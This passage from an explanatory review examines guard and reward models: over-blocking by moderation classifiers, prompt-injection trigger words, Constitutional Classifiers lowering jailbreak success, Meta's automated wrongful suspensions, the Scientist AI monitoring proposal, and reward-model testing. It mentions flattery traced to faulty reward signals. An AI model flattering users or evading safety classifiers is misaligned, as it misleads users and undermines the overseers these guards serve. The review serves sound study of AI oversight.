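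Trigger words have a similar effect. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a chatbot inside a text. Granite Guardian flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. Qwen3Guard's false flags rose from zero to four, and WildGuard's from one to three. The counts are small, but nearly every model that made mistakes made more as the number of trigger words rose.

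LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts. That is a good result, but a model that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test that size. On the 10 million messages above, that rate would produce about 90,000 wrong flags. Benchmarks with a few hundred harmless examples are too small to measure the false positive rates that matter at this scale.

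Lek and colleagues also tested whether guards asked to judge an answer were judging the prompt instead. They paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. An early version of HaloGuard had the same fault as the guards whose flag rates rose. A guard with this fault may block a chatbot's polite refusal of a dangerous request.

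LLaDA-Guard's makers blame such shortcuts on the usual training objective, which asks only for the right label. A model can satisfy it by finding a few telling words and ignoring the rest. Their guard estimates how probable the text itself would be under each label:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

This method hides some of the words and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then compares the results to produce a score, and a positive score means "unsafe". Every word can affect the score, so one alarming phrase should count for less. On five test sets, the method beat prompting the same network directly for a label by about four points of F1 on average. It also takes more computation because the model makes three estimates for each label by default.

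### Another company's rules

A guard can also fail because it learned rules that differ from the platform's. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobloxGuard-Eval, a benchmark based on the rules of the gaming platform Roblox, where the researchers work. It has 2,872 conversations, and at least two of three policy experts had to agree on each label. Its 23 categories include familiar harms such as terrorism, but also profanity, political figures, requests for donations and attempts to move users to another platform.

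Four of the six rival models scored below 30 on F1: Llama Guard 3 (3.5), WildGuard (15.1), NemoGuard (23.6) and BingoGuard (25.9). ShieldGemma scored 55.5 and GPT-4o scored 66.3. WildGuard scored between 64 and 99.5 on the study's twelve other benchmarks.

Guards can get these scores without having become bad at recognising harm, because most public guards learn a fixed list of harms. A model that was never trained to block donation requests will let them through, which may be correct under its own rules. But an operator who picks a guard for its score on public benchmarks, and then uses it to enforce different rules, may have almost no protection in the categories that the guard never learned.

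Roblox's own model scored 79.6, but without synthetic training data it scored 20.3, in the same range as the weak rivals. Nandwana and colleagues made this data, which was much of the training set, by giving a language model Roblox's policy and having it invent violations. They present the 79.6 as evidence that the model adapts to new rulebooks without special tuning, but the drop suggests instead that training on examples written for the operator's own rules can make a large difference.

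Both of these comparisons come from the makers of a competing guard, who choose the benchmarks and settings. Most other comparisons do too, including the tests of HaloGuard 2.0. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, because it performed best that way. Loose mode would presumably have blocked fewer harmless prompts. They also used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, although an operator could tune the threshold for each.

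Different teams can report very different scores for the same model. Nandwana and colleagues report an F1 of 59.5 for NemoGuard on the ToxicChat benchmark, while Lek and colleagues report 76.8. For WildGuard on SafeRLHF, the two teams report 64.2 and 92.4, but Lek and colleagues used only a filtered subset of the examples. Differences of one or two points between the top guards mean very little. The large differences in over-blocking deserve more weight, but a team with no guard of its own to promote should repeat the measurements.

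### A filter for one narrow subject

Anthropic is one of the few developers to have published figures for a guard on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for questions and answers about weapons capable of mass casualties. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's question, and another scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

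In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the chatbot's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the chatbot rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. If accurate, it would mean 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

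*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that uses less computation and refuses fewer requests. A small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal state screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. This takes about a fortieth of the computation of running a large classifier on every exchange, and the system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some attacks succeeded against both generations.

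Two stages help because the first can wrongly flag many messages and the second will clear most of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the second catches 95% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless ones. On the 10 million messages, that would reduce the wrong flags from 99,900 to about 5,000. The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If one classifier wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the other probably will too.

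The narrow subject also makes a low refusal rate easier to achieve, because most conversations are unrelated to it. The mistaken refusals presumably affect the few people who do work near it, such as chemists and biologists, and an average over all traffic can't show how often they get refused. Even at a low rate, most refusals could be mistakes. If one request in a million were dangerous, 10 million requests would include ten dangerous ones, but there would be 5,000 refusals. A developer might reasonably accept that ratio for weapons, but it would be hard to justify for profanity.

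### Languages and dialects

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a tenth of harmless messages are written in a particular dialect, and a moderation model wrongly flags 2% of these and 1% of the rest. Speakers of that dialect then receive 18% of the wrong flags, but the overall false positive rate is 1.1%, close to the 1% rate for everyone else.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that people labelling tweets for several widely used datasets tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to mark it as offensive, so part of the bias came from how researchers had set up the task. That same year, Davidson,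 Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Those classifiers were far simpler than today's guards, and a large language model has been trained on much more dialect, but later evidence suggests that the problem persists in a different form. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, a 2024 study by Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, tested how three language models judged the toxicity of text in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. The models' judgments varied across dialects, though they differed more from human raters' judgments than from one dialect to another. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were also less accurate on African American Language. Neither study tested a deployed guard, and the comparisons by Lek and colleagues and by Nandwana and colleagues don't separate results by dialect. We therefore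 know little about how often current guards wrongly block dialect speakers.

The rules may also not fit languages other than English. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) argue in *IndicGuard* that most guards and their training data reflect English and Western ideas of harm, and miss insults and incitement that depend on caste, religion or local politics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. It outperformed CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, in the languages they compared, and also worked in several languages absent from its training data, such as Konkani and Dogri.

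However, most of the multilingual data is English or Hindi text run through Google Translate. A translated test can show whether a guard can process Tamil, but it contains few of the slurs, jokes and code words that Tamil speakers use. A guard could do well on it and still miss local abuse, or block local slang that only sounds abusive.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

The largest current change in moderation is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had long used older classifiers to find suspect posts, and it paid companies such as Accenture for people to review them, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on those companies and more on advanced AI systems. It said that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation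 as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while previous systems covered about 80 languages.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of all review requests at Meta by June. Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of the year. In Meta's own tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

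Some Meta employees object that the company is rolling out AI moderation too fast and with too little oversight. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports one insider's claim that the models still remove harmless posts or shadow-ban them (hide them without telling the author). The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost is the reason for it.

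The company and the insider could both be right. If human reviewers made 1,000 errors on some set of cases, a model with 13% fewer would still make 870. Without the human error rate, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model's error rate is high. The 13% figure also doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations, or show whether the same people bear the errors as before. Thousands of reviewers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while one model is likely to repeat the same mistake in every similar case.

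The Decoder notes that the models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers were too quick to remove posts in a certain dialect, as the labellers of 2019 were, a model could learn to do the same. Meta says it tests its systems for bias. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it says it also compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the systems. This comparison should catch careless errors by ordinary reviewers, but not a bias that the experienced ones share.

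According to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and about one removal in ten was wrong. Wrongful removals were thus less than 0.1% of all content, so the false positive rate was at most about a tenth of the 1% in the base-rate example. But people post hundreds of billions of items each quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion is 100 million.

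Precision on Instagram then rose from more than 87% in that quarter to around 92% in mid-2026, while Facebook's was around 91%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The increase coincided with the arrival of the language models, but Meta had also been narrowing its use of automated removals since early 2025, so the models may not account for the whole increase.

These figures have several limits. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed content under its own rules. In *Precision* (2025), it acknowledges that the labellers sometimes err and that the measure covers most enforcement actions but not all. A global average can't show whether errors are concentrated in one language or country, and an average over a long period can hide a short spike in errors. At the end of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for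 what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

Precision also doesn't measure harm to people from rule-breaking content that stays up. Meta tracks such content separately through prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

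### Wrongful suspensions

Averages also count every mistake equally, whether it hides a holiday photo or shuts down a business. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes their case and that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only when the New York Times intervened.

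Meta said that its older tools, not its new language models, had banned all five accounts that the newspaper asked about. Meta announced in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin describes an automated system rejecting Hanson's appeal. Her case began around the time of the announcement, so it isn't evidence of how Meta handles appeals now. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

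The most prominent error came on 17 October 2026, when Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition. The group was holding nearly 3,000 protests against President Trump that day and urging people to vote early. Its account was offline for roughly 90 minutes from about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, and organisers couldn't fully use it until after 5:30.

Meta gave two explanations for suspending the No Kings Instagram account. That day, a spokesman said that automated systems had reacted to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). The next day, the spokesman instead said that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts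 that looked like a bot (Business Standard, 2026, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*). An automated review restored the account about an hour after the suspension. Meta didn't identify the tool or the person running it.

If the second explanation is right, the error came from a security system that monitors traffic, not from a language model judging the coalition's posts. It is unclear whether that system is a trained classifier or a fixed limit on requests. It may even have correctly detected that software was making the requests. The mistake would then be the suspension, a drastic response to fast browsing that cut off a protest group's main channel at the height of its protests.

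Ten days later, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an outreach page for the Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon, while her team was posting from a rally a week before the election. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice cited rules on "account integrity". Nixon said the page was back about an hour later, according to *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?* (Ferguson, 2026). Meta blamed automation for this error too, but neither report establishes what kind of system was responsible. A system that looks for unusual activity would be most likely to make mistakes when an account is unusually busy, which for a campaign is when a suspension does the most damage.

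In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts before the presidential runoff. It also objected that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The translation error came from a generative system, but Meta attributed the restrictions only to technical faults. A court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said that it had been treated unfairly too.

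Critics see political bias in these cases. Legum lists several Trump critics whose accounts or advertisements Meta restricted, including Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Meta later described these restrictions as errors. The list can't establish whether Meta is biased, because it leaves out people with other political views, or none, who lost their accounts in the same way. Separating bias from ordinary error would require comparing how often Meta wrongly suspends similar accounts on each side, and only Meta has the data. Bias could also arise without anyone at the company intending it. If one side's supporters organise more protests or use more automated tools, a system that penalises bursts of activity will suspend more of their accounts.

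## Why has safety research concentrated on generative models, and is that justified?

Researchers have documented the errors of moderation models for years, but have mostly called this work fairness research rather than safety research. Whether safety research neglects non-generative models therefore depends partly on what counts as safety research.

### What the counts show

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the closest thing to a census. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

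The count doesn't sort papers by type of model, and its definitions partly determine the answer. A safety paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems". Robustness work on narrow models went into a separate class, and most work on discrimination went into ethics, so a study of a hate-speech classifier was unlikely to count as safety. Silva chose this narrow definition because it matches the one in AI developers' safety frameworks.

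The count shows that research on these models exists. Several papers from 2020 to 2022 on racial bias in toxicity and hate-speech classifiers were counted as ethics research. Another 883 ethics papers dealt mainly with allocative fairness, which concerns who gets things like loans and jobs. Classifiers and scores often make or inform those decisions.

Safety research hasn't always been about chatbots. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that a significant portion of papers concerned safe reinforcement learning, with "control", "agent" and "explore" among the prominent terms. The recent turn to language models also isn't limited to safety research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models had shifted research priorities across 77 computer science conferences.

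Alignment researchers have also studied some non-generative models closely. OpenAI researchers measured reward model overoptimisation in 2022, and Anthropic has published detailed work on its guard models. Alignment researchers have mostly left retrievers, medical backbones and platform moderation to other fields. The premise is therefore more defensible in a narrower form, that alignment research has paid little attention to embedding and moderation models, which other researchers have studied at length. The balance between generative and other models may differ in benchmarks, grants and laboratories' safety reports, which a count of conference papers doesn't cover.

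Researchers might also be following a shift in use towards generative models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads of a sample of popular models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Embedding and classification models accounted for about 75% of downloads before late 2022. In 2025, embedding models and text classifiers made up about 32%, compared with 20% for text generators and 23% for image generators. However, the most downloaded model on the site was a classifier that detects sexual images, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

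Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, and closed models such as those in ChatGPT aren't counted. But the figures suggest that non-generative models are still common, though their share is shrinking.

### A legal test that asks for generation

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. This definition doesn't mention generating content, but the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) does. Under that test, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate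 language, or generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. For many language models the estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. The draft threshold was ten times lower, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that the draft figure was based on smaller models from non-commercial research projects, which it considered unrepresentative.

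The Commission requires generation on the grounds that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but the Commission includes them because their output is flexible.

The test allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations passes it but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general. The Commission gives examples of only the first kind, and none of them is a classifier, an embedding model or a reward model.

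If a company turns the 600-million-parameter model into an embedding model, the new model fails the test however much compute went into it, because it outputs vectors. Yet other companies could build it into search engines, spam filters and recommendation systems, and such uses are close to what the Act describes. The second exception might cover the model, but someone would have to argue that it does.

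The company's modification would probably also be too small to trigger the duties. According to a European Commission Q&A page, a company that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original developer still has to document the backbone for companies that build on it.

The guidelines also mention reward models, in an annex on measuring compute. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train them towards 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". This accounting rule doesn't imply that reward models have little influence. A developer above that level must assess the sources of systemic risks, which could include a reward model.

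The guidelines aren't legally binding, and other rules cover high-risk uses and online platforms. The Commission's test uses generation as a sign of generality, which doesn't mean the Commission considers classifiers safe.

### Open-ended output

There are good reasons to give generative models extra attention. A guard model might choose between two labels, while a chatbot that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 chooses among about 10⁵¹⁸ possible answers, and nobody can list in advance what might be wrong with them. Some of those answers contain working malware or instructions for making a weapon, so a criminal can gain far more from a chatbot than from a spam filter. A generative model connected to tools can also act on its own output.

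Generative models can do more kinds of harm, but non-generative models may still be hard to check. A guard model, for example, has only two labels but can receive an unlimited number of inputs.

Generative models' faults are also easier to see. Users can complain about goblins in a chatbot's answers, but not about a document that a retriever never showed them. This helps explain the focus on generative models but is a poor justification for it, because a hidden error can do as much damage as an obvious one.

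If the main justification is the risk of losing control of AI, conference papers reflect it only weakly. In Silva's count, 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72%. Those topics can also be relevant to loss of control. Conference papers also miss some of the safety community's work, because the community developed largely outside universities.

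### Predictors without goals

A deeper argument is that a model which only predicts has no reason to deceive anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base a research programme on this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most such scenarios. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and use it to estimate the probability that a statement is true, but it would have no preferences about outcomes and almost no ability to act.

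They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. By this standard a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss has no goals, but one whose training counts one class double does have a preference. Suppose 40% of posts of a certain type are harmful. With ordinary training, the best output for these posts is 0.4. If harmful posts count double, training instead minimises

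−2 · 0.4 · log q − 0.6 · log(1 − q)

The lowest value is at q = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57, so the classifier rates harm as more likely than not. An operator could get the same cautious decisions by keeping the accurate estimate of 0.4 and flagging every post with a probability above one third. Scientist AI uses this second approach, in which the predictor outputs probabilities and separate code determines what to do about them.

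*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. The theorem's main condition is that training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on what happened after people used the model's predictions. A search model retrained on the clicks its own rankings attracted would break this condition. If the condition and several other assumptions hold, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that.

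Suppose a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰, but it could be as high as 10% if a single cause could produce them all. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a coincidence is improbable when training contains no signal about consequences. However, experiments would have to show how improbable it is in a real network. They also specify what the system must do to prepare its data but have not yet provided an algorithm.

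Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, it covers only hidden goals, not human misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its standard for the predictor is the best inference from the data, not the truth. Given only the 2,000 images from the two invented hospitals, even an ideal predictor could rely on the tint and misdiagnose the same patients.

Existing classifiers also differ from the proposed predictor, Scientist AI, which must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A moderation model usually learns what labellers said about a post, and a reward model learns what they preferred. A reward model's usual loss is a log-likelihood, so by Bengio and colleagues' definition it need not have goals of its own. But Bengio and colleagues also list reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model supplies the scores, among the ways that language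 models acquire goals. A language model may therefore acquire goals in training even if the reward model that scores it has none.

The proposal would also make gatekeepers more important, because the safety of powerful agents would depend on a predictor's accuracy. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says it expects to use Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. According to the 2025 paper, such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

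### Harm without goals

Predictive models can do serious harm without having goals. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They identified 47 such systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight, including tools for setting bail, hiring staff and investigating families. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

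Some objections are about the accuracy of the predictions. A company that sold a sepsis-warning tool to hundreds of American hospitals claimed a ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (guessing would give 0.5), but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Another tool estimates the risk that defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. In some places that use it, such crimes were less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so a score that originally meant a 20% risk would mean roughly 2% there. As a result, courts detained too many people.

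Better predictions wouldn't resolve every objection. A court might correctly predict that a defendant is likely to reoffend and set a high bail, which can make reoffending more likely. People also need a way to challenge mistakes. The Dutch government used an algorithm to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data that the parents couldn't contest. The government eventually resigned over the scandal.

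Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify any exception. Their evidence is more than enough to show that systems other than agents can be dangerous, but it gives weaker support for presuming illegitimacy. They chose the eight cases for their impact, so the cases can't show how often such systems do harm. Human judgement is also inconsistent and biased, as they acknowledge, so a flawed tool may still be better than the officials it replaces.

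Most gatekeepers fall outside their definition. They exclude automated essay grading, for example, because it imitates past judgements instead of predicting an event. Most guard and reward models also imitate past judgements. But several of the objections still apply to gatekeepers, including poor proxies, changing data, weak appeals and the gap between a prediction and a decision. Meta's suspension of the No Kings account may illustrate that gap.

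### How far one error spreads

A shared backbone can carry a flaw into many products. One version of CLIP, the image model with the text-logo flaw, accounts for 2.1% of all downloads in Longpre and colleagues' filtered count. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit values from their backbones. Studying generative models reveals part of this problem, because the same preferences appeared in the language models' own predictions. But it won't reveal flaws that later training adds, such as the preference for machine-written text that retrievers learned from MS MARCO.

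Outsiders often can't look for such flaws. Christian and colleagues could score every one-word answer only because the ten reward models they studied were open. A common complaint is that few laboratories publish the reward models behind their products, which is plausible, though a reliable count is hard to find. OpenAI described its faulty reward signals after the flattery and goblin incidents, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis from a description. Openness about training data is also declining. Models with available training data made up 79% of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample up to 2022, and about 40% in 2025. Because of this secrecy, developers are often the only people who can find out whether the hidden models are worse.

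The case for more attention is strongest for reward models and guards, even for someone who cares only about powerful agents, because reward models shape what agents learn to pursue and guards are meant to stop agents that go wrong. Alignment researchers have less reason to study search and platform moderation because other fields already do, but they could learn from those fields' methods.

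## How can a reward model be tested before another model is trained on it?

A policy keeps what it learned from a faulty reward model, so it is best to find faults before training the policy. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model gives the best answer the highest score. This test is quick and predicts well how a reward model will perform in some uses, but it is much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

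### One right answer out of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used version of this test, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and earns a point if that one scores highest. Guessing would earn 25%, compared with 50% on tests that use pairs. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from the tests that developers later run on the finished policy, so benchmark scores could match the policy's test results partly because the prompts overlapped.

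The prompts cover six areas, including maths and safety, and the wrong answers differ in each. For factual accuracy, language models wrote some of the wrong answers without being told to make mistakes, and others under instructions to include subtle errors. Two more language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. For precise instructions, each prompt includes a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". For focus, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.

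The last area, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers. A policy trained on a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would learn to say "red" every time.

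Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest-scoring model, a Llama-based Skywork model from Liu and colleagues, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on following precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak chatbot, because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, so the choice of answer had less effect on accuracy. The benchmark may therefore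 be less useful for predicting best-of-n results with a strong chatbot.

### High scores and poor training

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting each time from the same Tulu chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores are only comparable within a column.

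| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

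The benchmark identified the reward models that the researchers had spoiled by reversing the preferences. Above that level, a higher score made almost no difference to the trained policy's performance. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all brought the policy to about 60. These nine came from the policy's own lineage and had trained on similar prompts. The three highest scorers, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, brought it to only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu and that Llama model descend from the same base model, so even a modest difference in lineage seems to matter.

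Without the three spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's score is −0.72, calculated from the published figures. The correlation is negative because the highest scorers in this group happened to have the wrong backbone, not because a low score is desirable. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own backbone instead of downloading the model.

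The Llama-based models also did best at picking among 16 answers from the same chatbot that they later failed to improve. They could evidently rank its answers at the start, so their failure must have some other cause, perhaps the size of the gaps between their scores or how they scored the new answers that the chatbot wrote as it changed.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the size of the gaps. In reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average score on that question. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write score about the same, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance:

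reward variance = average of ( r(x, y) − average score )², over the policy's own answers y to question x

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a wrong, an adequate or an excellent answer, and a developer can choose between two reward models.

| Answer | True reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Adequate | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.51 | 0.8 |

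Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks one wrong, scoring the adequate answer above the excellent one. But the reward variance is 0.00007 for A and 0.19 for B, and in the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the true reward at first rises 52 times as fast under B. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, A would give the better result, since it leads to the excellent answer and B to the adequate one. With a penalty of β = 0.1, however, the average true reward starts at 0.60 and reaches only 0.63 even with the best possible policy for A, compared with 0.82 for B.

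Developers could multiply A's scores by 50. They usually put reward models on a common scale, and Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards in their experiments. But a common scale doesn't help if A uses most of its range on distinctions that don't matter to this policy. For example, A might score gibberish at −1 and fluent text at about 0.5 when the policy never writes gibberish.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether proxy or true, is at least proportional to

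1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

B's variance is 2,800 times A's, so the guaranteed minimum training time is about 14 times as long for A. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This is less surprising given that accuracy in that theorem counts all pairs of possible answers, and a policy rarely writes most of those answers. The proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with high variance sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

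The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so training with the same reward model can change one policy quickly and another hardly at all. This might explain the poor results of the Llama-based models, although Malik and colleagues did not measure variance in their runs. A developer can estimate the variance before training by sampling several answers to each question from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. High variance speeds up training even if the reward model ranks answers wrongly, in which case the policy will get worse faster.

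### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy also may not show how a reward model chooses between answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Both write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, and they were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, including a pairwise version of RewardBench 2.

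The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

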